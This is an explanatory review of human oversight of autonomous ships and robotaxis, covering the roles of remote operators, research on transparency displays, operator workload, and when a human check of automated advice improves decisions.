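# Human oversight and decision burden for operators of autonomous vessels and vehicles

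## What do the people who oversee autonomous ships and vehicles do?

In an autonomous ship or vehicle, software steers, sets the speed and chooses the path for some or all of a journey. People oversee it from on board or from control rooms that may be thousands of kilometres away. Their work ranges from watching every second of a drive to answering one yes-or-no question about a row of traffic cones. An *operator* is anyone who monitors, advises or can take control of an autonomous ship or vehicle, on board or remotely.

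The biggest driverless fleets on the road are robotaxis, which carry passengers within a set area with nobody at the wheel. *Autonomous vehicles* (International Energy Agency [IEA], 2026) counted 8,000 of them in about 20 cities, after the fleet more than doubled in a year. Most commercial services run in China and the United States. Waymo, the leading American company, had about 4,000 cars by October 2026. That month, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reported that the company was aiming for 20,000 by the end of 2027.

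There are far fewer autonomous ships than vehicles. *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), described the number of crewless or remotely operated ships as limited, though more trials are succeeding. In Japan, four ships had passed government inspection as autonomous vessels by March 2026, according to The Nippon Foundation (2026), which backs the project: a passenger ferry, a roll-on/roll-off ship and two container ships. Three Norwegian cargo ships sail with their chief engineer ashore, according to *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, an article from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. One of the country's autonomous cargo ships, the all-electric Marit, still carried two people while awaiting final approval. The vessels that operate with nobody aboard are small and specialised. One of them,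 the 24-metre Reach Remote 1, surveys the seabed in the North Sea, and its builder, Kongsberg, has delivered a sister vessel to Australian waters.

### Levels of autonomy, and who has to watch

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the middle levels differ mainly in what the human must do. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times and be ready to take over instantly. The IEA estimates that about half the new cars sold in 2025 had such a system. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the system signals. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot worked at up to 95 km/h and gave ten seconds' warning, in which a car at that speed travels about 260 metres. The company dropped it from its latest model update in early 2026. At Level 4, nobody has to take over. Within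 its permitted area and conditions, the system handles its own failures and brings the car to a safe stop, known as a minimal-risk condition.

Robotaxis count as Level 4, but Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, suggests that a Waymo car arguably drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds whenever it requests remote help. He argues that a person can count as a driver without a pedal to press.

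The IMO used a different scale in a review of its rules that it completed in 2021. At degree one, seafarers on board run the ship with some automated help. At degree two, people elsewhere control the ship, but seafarers remain aboard. At degree three, the ship is controlled remotely with no seafarers aboard, and at degree four, the ship's own system decides and acts. The scale shows where the people are but not how closely they have to watch, and a ship can move between several degrees in one voyage. The Norwegian ships don't fit the scale neatly because the engineer is ashore while the navigators are on the bridge.

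### The officer on the bridge

The officer of the watch looks out at the water, monitors the radar, an electronic chart and the positions that other ships broadcast, and feels the ship move. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, splits navigation into two tasks. The first, avoiding grounding, is already largely automated using the chart, satellite positioning and autopilot. The second, avoiding other ships, is still manual and takes more or less all of the officer's attention in dense traffic.

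Decision support for collision avoidance typically draws predicted tracks and computes the closest point of approach (the smallest distance two ships will reach if neither changes course or speed). It may also recommend a manoeuvre, which the officer can ignore. *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain* (Saghafian, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 69 Swedish maritime pilots, the local experts who guide ships through confined waters, about software that predicts a ship's course. The pilots used it often and valued it, but many had taught themselves to use it, and they had trouble spotting sensor errors.

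Any recommendation has to comply with the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. The crossing rule matters most in what follows. When two power-driven ships cross with a risk of collision, the ship that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side gives way and, if circumstances allow, avoids passing ahead of the other. The other ship keeps its course and speed. It may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the give-way ship is not acting as it should, and must do so once the give-way ship can no longer avoid the collision alone. The rules set no distances for these actions. As Porathe points out, they require "early and substantial" action and good seamanship, so a programmer has to supply numbers that the rules leave to judgement.

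Porathe estimates that an officer who has been following an encounter can act within seconds, an advantage that a supervisor ashore lacks.

### The supervisor in a remote operations centre

A remote operations centre (ROC) lets people supervise or control a ship from elsewhere. In the arrangement Porathe describes, the supervisor plans and uploads the voyage, monitors progress, and can change the plan or order a new course or speed. At the Norwegian company Massterly, the technician ashore has alarms, camera feeds and drawings of the ship's layout, and spends much of the shift talking to the bridge crews, according to WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. A mobile centre that supported the Japanese ferry analyses weather and monitors the equipment for faults, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start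 Commercial Service in Japan* (2026).

*Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026) gives the best account of what working centres are like, based on interviews with and observations of 44 maritime professionals on ferries and ashore. One centre had up to 13 screens at a single workstation, and the systems all worked differently. During another visit, the researchers saw the connection to a ship drop out. Engineers on board were used to catching faults by an odd sound or the smell of hot insulation before any alarm went off, but none of those cues reach the shore. On one hybrid ferry, the engineers estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false. The study is qualitative and covers Nordic ferries, so its figures are examples and can't be used as general rates, but much of the other research on these centres relies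 on simulators or expert opinion.

Porathe sketches a display, not yet an installed system, to show what a supervisor has to take in from a single alert. A chime sounds and a screen appears with an orange border, which means a warning that requires no manual action. An icon shows a ship on the port (left-hand) bow, from the angle an officer on the bridge would see. Under the crossing rule, that ship should give way. A shrinking red pie chart counts down the time until the automation carries out its suggested manoeuvre, in this case a round turn to starboard. A weather icon gives light, wind, sea state and visibility, because different rules apply in fog. A line of text or a chart explains how the software interprets the encounter, with the planned route of the supervisor's own ship and the assessed routes of the others.

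The supervisor can then let the countdown run, click on an alternative manoeuvre, or correct the software's assumptions. For instance, if the other ship announces its intentions by radio, the supervisor can update those assumptions by clicking on the matching route. Manual control is the last resort. If nobody answers or the link is down, the ship acts alone. Porathe concedes that the design's main weakness is its reliance on the software to classify the situation correctly, since the software may misread the most important alarms.

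He wants the override because of what happened to the cruise ship Viking Sky off Norway in March 2019. According to his reconstruction, based on an interim investigation and press reports, the automation shut down the diesel generators in a storm because their lubricating oil was low. The crew could not delay the shutdown until the ship reached sheltered water, half an hour away. The ship, with 1,373 passengers and crew, drifted to within a ship's length of grounding before the engineers restarted the generators.

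Porathe asks whether a supervisor has six seconds or six minutes to respond, and settles on minutes for someone who has been busy with another vessel. He proposes scheduling supervisors at different "readiness levels" through the day, so that a ship's software can allow for how long a human will take to respond. SINTEF describes a related arrangement in a Norwegian demonstration. In quiet periods, the screens show only the most critical information about each ship, and when one ship has a problem, they switch to a full view of it. If several ships have trouble at once, another crew ashore takes over some of them.

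### The safety operator in a test car

Companies that test automated driving often keep a trained person behind the wheel. This safety operator can see the road directly and reach the controls, and may also have a screen that shows what the software detects and plans. The operator often has to notice a problem and take over without the prompt that the system gives in a handover. At 35 miles per hour (56 km/h), a common limit on city streets, a car covers about 16 metres every second, so the operator can have as little as a second or two to act.

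Having a safety operator in the car also changes what remote workers must guarantee. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 inquiry into seven American companies, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argued that a car with nobody at the wheel needs much stricter remote safeguards than one with a human backup. The argument is sound up to a point, since only the person in the car can brake in time when the software fails to.

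### The remote assistant of a robotaxi fleet

In remote assistance, a distant worker answers a vehicle's question or suggests a path while the vehicle keeps driving itself. Most of what is publicly known about the job comes from the companies' replies to Markey. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told him that specialists at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, can only inform and advise. If nobody answers a request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo gave the fullest reply. That reply and Waymo's earlier public explanation, *Fleet response* (2024), together describe how a request is handled from start to finish.

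Suppose a car comes to a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The software sends a request for help, which it may do even when it could proceed confidently. A matching system passes the request to a free agent with the right certification in Arizona, Michigan or the Philippines. The agent has not been watching any car before this. When the agent opens the request, they see live views from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, and they can rewind the footage to see how the scene came about. The question might be which lane the cones are meant to close. For harder cases, the agent can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or draw a path for it.

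While a request is pending, the car's software keeps driving and reassessing the scene. Waymo told the senator that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. If an answer comes, the software checks it against current conditions and may follow, delay or reject it. In one example, a car waited for a cyclist to pass before taking a suggested path. The exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, after which the agent returns to the pool. Transmission is a small part of that time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad. If advice cannot solve the problem, a roadside crew collects the car.

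A case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 did not follow the company's description of how the system is meant to work. According to a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

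The car acted correctly until the remote agent's wrong answer let it proceed, and the software's own check did not catch the error. Markey's office cited the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars would disregard dangerous advice. The incident shows that the check can fail, but the failure rate is unknown because none of the seven companies would disclose how frequently its workers step in. The office also raised the question of a slow connection, but the agent was in Michigan, so the longer delay to the Philippines was not a factor.

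In an emergency, remote agents do more than answer questions. The NTSB found that after a Waymo car struck a student, who had minor injuries, an agent called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. Remote advice isn't always enough in an emergency. *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (Axios, 2026) reports that a police officer got into a Waymo car at the scene of a shooting and drove it out of the way.

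Motional divides the work a little differently. The car stops and sends a proposed plan with its request, and the agent approves the plan or suggests another. The job also changes as the software improves. According to Motional's letter to Markey, unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. Working conditions also vary between companies. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

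### The remote driver

A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates a vehicle directly, using camera images that arrive slightly late. Of the companies that answered Markey, only Tesla described this as part of its service, and it did so as a last resort. Its operators may take direct control of a robotaxi moving at no more than 2 mph (3 km/h), and the system then caps the speed at 10 mph (16 km/h). This is meant to let them move a stranded car without waiting for someone to reach it.

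Tesla's low speed cap on remote driving makes sense given the delay. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels nearly five metres at 35 miles per hour and a little over one metre at Tesla's limit. A remote assistant can work with the same lag because the onboard software handles the braking.

Ships tolerate more delay than vehicles do, but remote pilotage specialists told Man and Persson that delays beyond about one second may become unacceptable in time-critical manoeuvres. Porathe thinks it is safer for a remote operator to set a heading and speed, or drag a waypoint on a chart, than to control the ship by hand, and would reserve a joystick for emergencies.

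### What these jobs ask of a person

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, use several terms to describe such jobs. *Situation awareness* means perceiving what is around (usually called level 1), understanding what it means (level 2) and projecting what comes next (level 3). For the supervisor with the orange-bordered screen, level 1 is seeing a ship to port, level 2 is understanding that the ship should give way, and level 3 is foreseeing that it won't. *Mental workload* is the share of a person's limited attention and effort that a task takes up. It can be too high, but it can also be too low, as on a ferry crossing where nothing happens for half an hour.

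*Transparency* means showing the operator what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Several of the people Man and Persson interviewed blamed misplaced trust on a lack of transparency, after automated systems had changed mode during an approach without any alarm. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it enough. A supervisor who lets every countdown run because the last hundred manoeuvres were fine is showing automation bias, even if the next one is also fine.

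*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, makes the classic argument for why such jobs are hard. It predates all of these craft and is mainly about industrial process plants. Bainbridge argued that designers who see humans as unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator is left with the hardest tasks and must also watch the automation and take over when it fails.

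Bainbridge thought people were badly placed both to monitor automation and to take over from it. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for much more than half an hour on a display where little happens. Monitoring also poses a logical problem, because designers install an automatic controller that decides better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether it is deciding correctly. Taking over is even harder. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring has lost some expertise, and has to step in when something has gone wrong and the task needs more skill than usual. Operators also need time to work out what the process is doing. In the plants she wrote about, they came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but they have no time to do this when an alarm sounds.

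The argument applies more closely to ship supervisors than to robotaxi assistants. Porathe doubts that remote operators who have long lost the skill of handling a ship could manage in a fully manual mode. A robotaxi assistant who answers one request after another stays in practice at answering them. But Waymo also has a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, and as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. Cases like this are the subject of Bainbridge's last irony, that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human, may require the greatest investment in training the human.

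## Does more information improve operators' understanding or reduce their workload?

An obvious remedy for the problems Bainbridge described is a screen that shows the system's plans and the reasons for them. In most experiments, people with such a screen understood the system at least as well as people without one, and few reported a higher workload. But only some reported a lower one, and in some studies people took longer because they had more to read.

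### Plans, reasons and predictions

Researchers most often use a model that sorts the information a display can show into three levels, matching the three levels of situation awareness. Chen and colleagues proposed it in a 2014 US Army Research Laboratory report, and Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues returned to it in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018). Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and plans. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain those predictions are.

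For example, a robotaxi's remote assistant might see at level 1 that the car plans to wait behind a van. At level 2, the screen would add that the software has classed the van as queuing for a traffic light. At level 3, it would add that the software expects the van to move within 40 seconds. An assistant who can see that the van is parked and empty would then know which of the software's assumptions is wrong.

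Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants watched for threats while monitoring a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Each participant used four versions of the robot's display. The simplest showed the robot's state, surroundings and current goal. The second added the main reason for its actions, such as saving time or fuel, the third added its predictions, and the fourth added its uncertainty.

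Adding predictions to a display that already gave the robot's reasons helped participants understand those reasons better and predict what the robot would do. The gain was modest, since the choice of display accounted for only about 6% of the variation in comprehension scores. Showing uncertainty brought no further benefit, and workload was about the same with all four displays.

### The layers on a ship's display

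*Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) describes a layered display designed for people who supervise a ship's collision-avoidance system. Koen van de Merwe works at DNV, a Norwegian company that sets and checks technical standards for ships. According to his doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the group first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to work out what a supervisor needs to know.

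The designers organised the information by the system's steps: gathering data, analysing them, choosing a manoeuvre and carrying it out. The display shows these steps in reverse, starting with the decision. The designers reasoned that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision, and only then how it reached its decision.

Their example is a radar picture with the supervised ship in the centre and another ship approaching head-on. The first layer shows the supervised ship's planned track over the next three six-minute steps. The letters "GW" mean that the plan is to give way, and text at the side lists the ship's current and next actions. From this, the supervisor can tell that the ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard.

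The second layer adds the analysis. The oncoming ship turns red because its predicted closest point of approach is below the allowed minimum. Another ship turns orange because the system has to allow for it during the turn. Labels give the type of encounter and vessel. A marking around the supervised ship shows where it could go within six minutes, and tables list what the system considered when it chose a safe speed.

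The third layer adds the input data. Every ship the system has detected gets a green circle and a classification, and another table shows the condition of the sensors. This layer could help a supervisor catch the kind of software misreading that worries Porathe. For instance, a radar echo without a circle would suggest that the system has missed a ship.

These layers differ from Chen's levels. The first layer includes the planned track, which is a kind of prediction, and the deepest layer holds raw data instead of forecasts. Displays called "highly transparent" in different experiments can therefore show quite different things, which is one reason to compare results carefully. Van de Merwe and colleagues also warn that showing everything at once would probably overload the supervisor, and that single pieces of information might not explain enough.

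### What 34 navigators understood

The group then tested how much of this information helps. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), 34 navigators interpreted the display of a collision- and grounding-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. The researchers varied how much the display showed about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data, using four levels of transparency.

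They also used two levels of complexity. A situation was simple if the supervised ship could turn in any direction to avoid a collision, and complex if something blocked some of its options. A buoy beside the ship could be enough to make a crossing complex, so a complex situation did not have to contain more ships.

Navigators had better situation awareness when the display showed more information, and their mental workload did not rise. But when the display showed the system's reasoning, they took longer to understand its decisions and planned actions. Complex traffic lowered their situation awareness, increased their workload and slowed their understanding, regardless of how much the display showed.

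One important exception was that transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity on level 2 situation awareness. With more transparency, navigators understood the system's reasoning well even in complex traffic. A plausible explanation is that a constrained ship often has to do something that looks odd. For example, if a ship slows down where a navigator would expect it to turn to starboard, the navigator can see why from a marking that shows no room to starboard.

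Complex situations made the navigators' work harder, and the extra layers neither added to that workload nor reduced it. A company with overstretched supervisors therefore has no reason, from this evidence, to expect such a display to relieve them. Workload ratings also may not reflect delays, because a navigator who reads at a comfortable pace may feel no busier but still reach the answer later. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution about using the approach where time is critical.

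The test was also easier than a real shift would be. In the prepared situations, the supervised ship was in conflict with only one other ship at a time, and there was no bad weather or equipment failure. The navigators knew that each situation needed their attention, whereas a supervisor ashore may have to notice one after an uneventful hour. Even so, this is the most relevant experiment for autonomous ships, because it used professional navigators and a task close to supervisors' future work.

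### How far the result holds elsewhere

Before running the experiment, the group reviewed earlier studies in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022). They screened more than 1,500 papers and found 17 that met their criteria. None was about ships. More than half were military, and most of those concerned drones or support for ground troops. Twelve of the 17 used students or other people without professional experience of the task, and each study had between 10 and 176 participants.

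Nine of the studies measured situation awareness, which improved in some, stayed the same in others and worsened in none. Workload rose in only two studies. In one, eye-tracking showed that people looked at the fuller display for longer at a time. In the other, people supervised a robot that explained itself in text, and the increase came mainly from higher ratings of physical effort, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading. Workload fell or did not change in the other studies that reported it.

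The benefits of more information depended on what people had to do. People who assessed the system's proposals generally did so better without a higher workload, although it matters a great deal which proposals they accepted. People who supervised a system and could step in also tended to benefit. Those who only watched showed no clear pattern. A supervisor in a remote operations centre moves between all three roles, and spends most of a quiet crossing only watching.

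The answer also depends on how researchers measure understanding. They can pause a simulation and ask participants what is happening, or ask them afterwards how well they understood it. In one of the reviewed experiments, the questions during pauses revealed a benefit that participants' own ratings did not. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that such ratings may reflect confidence more than awareness. A manufacturer's report that operators feel better informed by its display may therefore not show that they are better informed.

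Meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of separate studies, do not settle the question. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) cites *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) as one of the reviews that link transparency to more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or higher workload. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

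The two conclusions can both be right, because some displays may have helped operators while others got in the way, leaving no clear benefit on average. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), an earlier review for Australia's defence research agency, found both effects across five experiments. Showing a system's reasoning generally improved performance, but adding still more information made performance worse in some of the experiments. It therefore makes more sense to ask which information helps, and when, than to look for a single average effect.

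### Information that saves a calculation

Studies of unmanned vehicles disagree about whether transparency slows people down. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), participants defended a base with a mixed team of unmanned vehicles and a software adviser. The basic display showed a map with the vehicles and their proposed routes. A second version added the adviser's reasoning, and a third added both its reasoning and its uncertainties. Participants did better with the fuller displays and did not report a significantly higher workload, but they took longer to respond. The researchers thought this was probably because participants had more to process.

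Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft found the opposite. In their experiment, 131 students each completed 200 missions. For each mission, they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two unmanned vehicles, and software recommended one. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily an enemy could discover the vehicle. The weight given to each factor varied between missions, and conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's values on these factors. The software was right 75% of the time.

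With the more transparent display, the students made correct decisions faster and rated their workload slightly lower, by a fifth of a standard deviation or less. The gain in speed was clear only among students who were not told how confident the software was in each recommendation.

The difference most likely comes from how much work the extra information replaced. With the simpler display, students who wanted to check a recommendation had to adjust each figure for the conditions themselves. The fuller display did much of this arithmetic for them, showing the adjusted figures in bar charts and marking the vehicle that the software rated better on each one. In the study by Stowers and colleagues, the explanations and uncertainties seem to have given participants more to think about without removing as much work.

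Some other results from the same Australian research programme support this finding, but some of its earlier experiments found no change in decision time or workload. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) later analysed the programme's experiments together in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* and found that higher transparency reduced both. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) also found that extra information led to faster decisions and a lower workload.

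This is the best evidence that more information can reduce an operator's workload, but it comes from a narrow task. The students made one decision at a time, with all the relevant facts on the screen and nothing else needing their attention. A ship's supervisor or a remote assistant has to find the relevant facts first.

On a ship, too, information can replace work or add to it. A supervisor checking a planned turn needs to know how close the other ships will come and how much room there is. If the display shows both, the supervisor doesn't have to work them out by eye or with radar tools. A table of sensor readings only adds to what the supervisor has to read, unless they already suspect a sensor fault.

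### Information that competes for attention

The most serious challenge to the idea that transparency always helps comes from nuclear power research. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) ran three experiments with licensed crews in a simulator of a whole plant. In the first two, the automation ran individual pieces of equipment. The more transparent displays showed the automation's activity beside the equipment it was running, and further screens gave more detail.

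According to the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, crews in these two experiments reported a lower workload, reacted faster to faults and noticed more of them. In the second experiment, they also rated their situation awareness higher when spoken messages explained why a piece of equipment had failed, but not when the messages only reported the failure.

In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures during plant start-up. Separate screens showed which step it was on, what it had done, what it would do next and any alerts. This time, situation awareness and workload did not change, but crews with the screens noticed fewer problems in the plant and checked its condition less often than crews without them.

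Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews struggled to watch the plant and the automation at once, and that the separate screens drew their attention away from the plant. The third experiment changed both the scope of the automation and how the screens presented it, so it can't show which change mattered more. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude only that designers should not assume the benefits carry over to this kind of automation.

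Supervising an autonomous ship is more like the third experiment than the first two, because the system runs long stretches of the voyage and the supervisor has to follow both the ship and the system. At a workstation as crowded as the one Man and Persson saw, another screen full of explanations would be one more thing among many for the supervisor to watch. The collision-avoidance display avoids adding a screen by drawing its layers on the radar picture that navigators already use, but this makes the picture more crowded, with labels and coloured symbols over the ships.

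Hiding less important information to reduce crowding can backfire. In *Advancing maritime technology* (2024), 16 marine engineers monitored a simulated ship's engine room from a computer, as they might from shore. One display showed every reading, while the other showed only the most important ones and required the engineers to click to open a box with the rest. The simpler display still included at least one reading that would reveal each fault.

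The engineers noticed two of the four faults, a worn cooling-water pump and a blocked air filter, more often and sooner with the full display than with the simpler one. The times partly reflect missed faults, because the researchers recorded each miss as the maximum of two minutes. There was no significant difference for the other two faults. In one pair of test runs, the engineers also found the simpler display more demanding and understood the engine's condition less well with it.

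The researchers think that opening the boxes added mental effort and narrowed the engineers' attention to one part of the engine. But in another pair of runs, engineers using the full display more often misremembered a reading that a fault had changed. The study was small and ran over video calls, and each test lasted under ten minutes. It still shows that the number of items on a screen is a poor measure of clutter, because a reading that takes a click to find can take an operator more effort than one that is always visible.

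### Information at the right moment

Remote operators of road vehicles need different information at different points in a journey. Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, asked nine specialists to rate 57 items that a screen could show, from 0 for irrelevant to 2 for necessary. They rated each item separately for each phase, from the car driving itself, through the human helping, to the car resuming. Four specialists rated the items for remote assistance and five for remote driving.

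In every phase of remote assistance, the specialists wanted the car's speed, the camera picture and a label showing who was in control. They never wanted the mileage or the oil level. The car's predicted path scored 0.5 while the car was driving itself and 1.75 while the assistant was guiding it. On average, the specialists thought a remote driver needed slightly more information than a remote assistant. The steering angle, for instance, got the top score for remote driving.

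The specialists were less interested in having the software explain itself. For remote assistance, an explanation scored 0.5 in every phase. For remote driving, it scored 1.4 while the human was taking over and 0.6 once the human was driving. These scores are rough because there were so few specialists, but the pattern makes sense, since an explanation helps someone who is still working out what is going on and is of little use to someone who is already steering.

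The low score for remote assistance also fits the questions assistants get. In the Austin school-bus case, the agent had to judge whether the bus had its signals on. A clear view of the lights and stop arms would answer that, but an explanation of the software's reasoning would not. Most transparency experiments vary what people learn about the system, so they don't show how much a remote assistant would gain from a better view of the street.

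Wolf and Diermeyer then tested a remote assistance display with 36 people, who clicked on photographs of a street to guide a car along it. One version showed the same information throughout, while the other removed some of it when the car was driving itself. Participants took an average of 64.8 seconds to finish with the changing display, compared with 76.7 seconds with the constant one. The changing display also had a higher usability score, at 76.6 out of 100 compared with 68.5.

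Everyone used the constant display first and then repeated the same scene with the changing one, so practice could explain some or all of the difference in time. Participants also made slightly more wrong clicks with the changing display, 14 compared with 10. The researchers did not measure situation awareness or workload, so the test offers only weak support for showing less information while nobody needs to act.

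Letting operators choose how much information to see has not worked better so far. When Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues gave people this choice, participants picked the fuller display on 41% of missions, mostly those that seemed difficult, but used the software's advice no more accurately.

How much the extra reading matters depends on what the craft does in the meantime. Each step in the plan on the ship's display lasts six minutes, so ten more seconds of reading would take up less than 3% of one step. A supervisor who opens the display well before the turn has time to study the reasons, but one who has just switched from another vessel seconds before the turn may have time only for the first layer.

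A car at 35 miles per hour covers more than 150 metres in ten seconds. A safety operator behind the wheel can use an explanation to learn how the software behaves, but has no time to read one when something goes wrong. A remote assistant usually has more time, because the car can wait or keep driving itself. Slow reading then mostly delays the passengers, unless the car has stopped where it blocks an ambulance or a lane of fast traffic.

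## Does more information lead operators to better decisions?

An operator who understands a recommendation still has to decide whether to follow it. Researchers call following a recommendation *compliance*, whether it is right or wrong. In several experiments, extra information led people to follow correct advice more often. It was less likely to help them reject wrong advice, which is the main reason to have a human check the recommendations.

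### Following a collision-avoidance aid

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, ran two experiments with a simplified ship-handling game. In each round, the participant steered one ship while another approached. After 16 seconds, software called Caskade recommended a left turn, a right turn or no change. The participant then had eight seconds to pause the game and choose. They could turn 15 or 30 degrees either way but not change speed. The game ran for another six seconds and then gave them a score.

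Caskade added up three penalties for turning left and three for turning right, each between 0 and 1, and recommended the turn with the lower total. The penalties were for passing close to the other ship, straying from the original heading and going against the collision regulations, which in this game favoured turning right to pass behind the other ship. Caskade could still recommend a left turn if it was much safer and more direct. For instance, penalties of 0.1, 0.2 and 1 for turning left total 1.3, which is lower than the 1.6 from penalties of 0.9, 0.7 and 0 for turning right.

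In the first experiment, 72 psychology students played 40 rounds online. Of these, 32 required a turn, and Caskade recommended the correct direction in 28 (87.5%). The researchers told the students which three factors Caskade weighed and that it sometimes made mistakes, but not how it combined the factors or how often it was wrong.

The students followed correct advice to turn 72% of the time and wrong advice 68% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, so there is little evidence that they could tell good advice from bad. They followed correct advice to turn right more often (82%) than correct advice to turn left (61%). They had learned the rule that favours a right turn, and many kept to it even when the software correctly advised a left turn.

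Pharmer and colleagues credit their explanation of the three factors with raising compliance, but they base this on a comparison with an earlier experiment. Everyone in the new experiment got the explanation, and the software had also changed, since the earlier version did not account for the collision regulations. The researchers also give two sets of figures for the earlier experiment. In one, participants followed 71% of all advice and 63% of advice to turn left. In the other, they followed 66% and 48%. The two sets may cover different rounds, but the new results show no real improvement over the first set.

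The paper is also inconsistent about safety. Its discussion of the first experiment reports that the ships passed farther apart than before, but its general discussion calls the distances equivalent. The benefit of following correct advice is clearer. Students who followed it passed the other ship at an average distance of 61 pixels, compared with 32 for those who rejected it.

### When a human check adds value

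These results allow a rough estimate of what the students' judgement was worth. Suppose there are only two choices, so that anyone who rejects wrong advice makes the right decision. The share of correct decisions is then:

0.875 × 0.72 + 0.125 × 0.32 ≈ 0.67

Students were right 67% of the time, counting both the correct advice they followed and the wrong advice they rejected. A student who always followed the software's advice would be right 87.5% of the time. Over the 32 turns, a typical student would reject about one of the software's four wrong recommendations, but also about eight of its 28 correct ones.

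The same reasoning works for any operator and any system. Let *r* be the share of advice that is right, *a* the share of right advice that the operator follows, and *b* the share of wrong advice that the operator follows. With the human check, the share of correct decisions is *ra* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*). Without it, the share is *r*. The check therefore adds value when the operator catches more errors than they introduce:

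(1 − *r*)(1 − *b*) > *r*(1 − *a*)

Rearranging gives:

(1 − *b*) / (1 − *a*) > *r* / (1 − *r*)

The left side is the rate at which the operator rejects wrong advice divided by the rate at which they reject right advice. The right side is the odds that the advice is right. For Caskade, those odds were 7 to 1, so students needed to reject wrong advice seven times as often as right advice. They rejected 32% of wrong advice and 28% of right advice, a ratio of about 1.1.

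The requirement rises steeply as the system improves. If the system is right 99% of the time, the operator must be 99 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. Even an operator who caught every error would do more harm than good if they also overruled more than about 1% of the correct recommendations. This illustrates Bainbridge's logical problem, that a person finds it harder to improve on a system's decisions as the system gets better.

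So far, this counts all mistakes equally, but some are much worse. If following wrong advice is *k* times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the operator needs only 1/*k* of the original ratio. The students' check would have been worthwhile if following wrong advice was more than about six times as harmful. That could be true in open water, where an unnecessary change of plan may add only a few minutes, while following bad advice could cause a collision. It is less likely in a narrow channel, where the rejected advice may have been the only safe option.

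The game does not show how people would treat plainly dangerous advice. Caskade's advice counted as wrong if it favoured the turn with the worse combined score, even if that turn kept the ships farther apart. In the second experiment, students who followed wrong advice passed the other ship at a distance of 56 to 58 pixels, compared with about 21 for those who rejected it.

A human check is most likely to help when the software is often wrong or the operator has information that the software lacks. It can also help when a reliable system refers only uncertain cases to the operator. A system that is right 99% of the time overall might be right in only 60% of the cases it refers. The check then improves decisions if the operator is more than one and a half times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. This is a good argument for remote assistance, as long as the software can identify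 when it is likely to be wrong.

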